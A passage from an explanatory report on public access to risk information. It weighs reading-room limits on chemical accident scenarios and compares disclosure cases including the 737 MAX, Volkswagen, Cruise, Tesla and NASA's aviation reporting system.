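The rules let residents read the scenarios that matter to them but make it hard to collect scenarios in bulk. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for all 15,000. A hundred people working together could do it in 15 months, so the limit would only delay a determined group. It also does little against an attacker who has already chosen a plant.

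This protection makes it harder for the public to get information. Some residents have to travel a long way to a reading room, and some may not want to give the government their name. Journalists and researchers without special permission cannot easily compare plants across the country. Researchers also have no good way to measure whether the rules have prevented an attack, since nobody knows what terrorists would have done with an open database.

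Another limit became clear in April 2013, when a fertiliser plant in the town of West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The plant's plan dealt with a leak of ammonia gas, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which was not on the EPA's list of chemicals, so a resident who had visited a reading room would have found no warning of it.

Reading rooms could suit the grid operator well. Residents could read the full incident report for their own district under supervision, but they couldn't copy the scores for the whole region. The operator could keep the network map out of the room.

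### The cases compared

| Case | Who had the explanation | Who did not | What followed | What it suggests about restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX before the first crash | Boeing | Pilots; the FAA, which had an inaccurate account | Two crashes and 346 deaths | Operators and regulators need the full account; it does not test a regime in which they have it |
| FAA's estimate of further MAX crashes | The FAA | Passengers | A second crash before anyone published the estimate | An informed regulator may accept a risk that the public has not had a chance to debate |
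| Documents on the MAX's return to service | Boeing and the FAA | Independent experts and passengers | A court upheld the secrecy to protect commercial information | Secrecy can continue without any test of its effect on safety |
| Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Regulators and the public | Outsiders measured the emissions and regulators forced a confession | Outside testing can replace access to code when the product is easy to test |
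| Cruise | Cruise; NHTSA had the video but a misleading report | The public, at first | Penalties, a recall and the loss of a permit | Overseers need raw records as well as a company's account |
| Tesla's crash narratives | Tesla and NHTSA | Drivers, researchers and the public | Reporters reconstructed some crashes; the released robotaxi narratives revealed a hazard | Withholding whole narratives hides useful warnings, and sometimes facts that favour the company |
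| NASA's aviation reports | NASA knows the reporter's name briefly; everyone can read many of the accounts | The FAA and employers do not learn the name | More than two million reports | Strong support for hiding identities, but not for hiding faults |
| Chemical accident scenarios | Plants, officials and anyone who visits a reading room | People who want copies or a national database | Local access continues; the effect on terrorism is unknown | Limits on collecting can protect security without shutting out residents |
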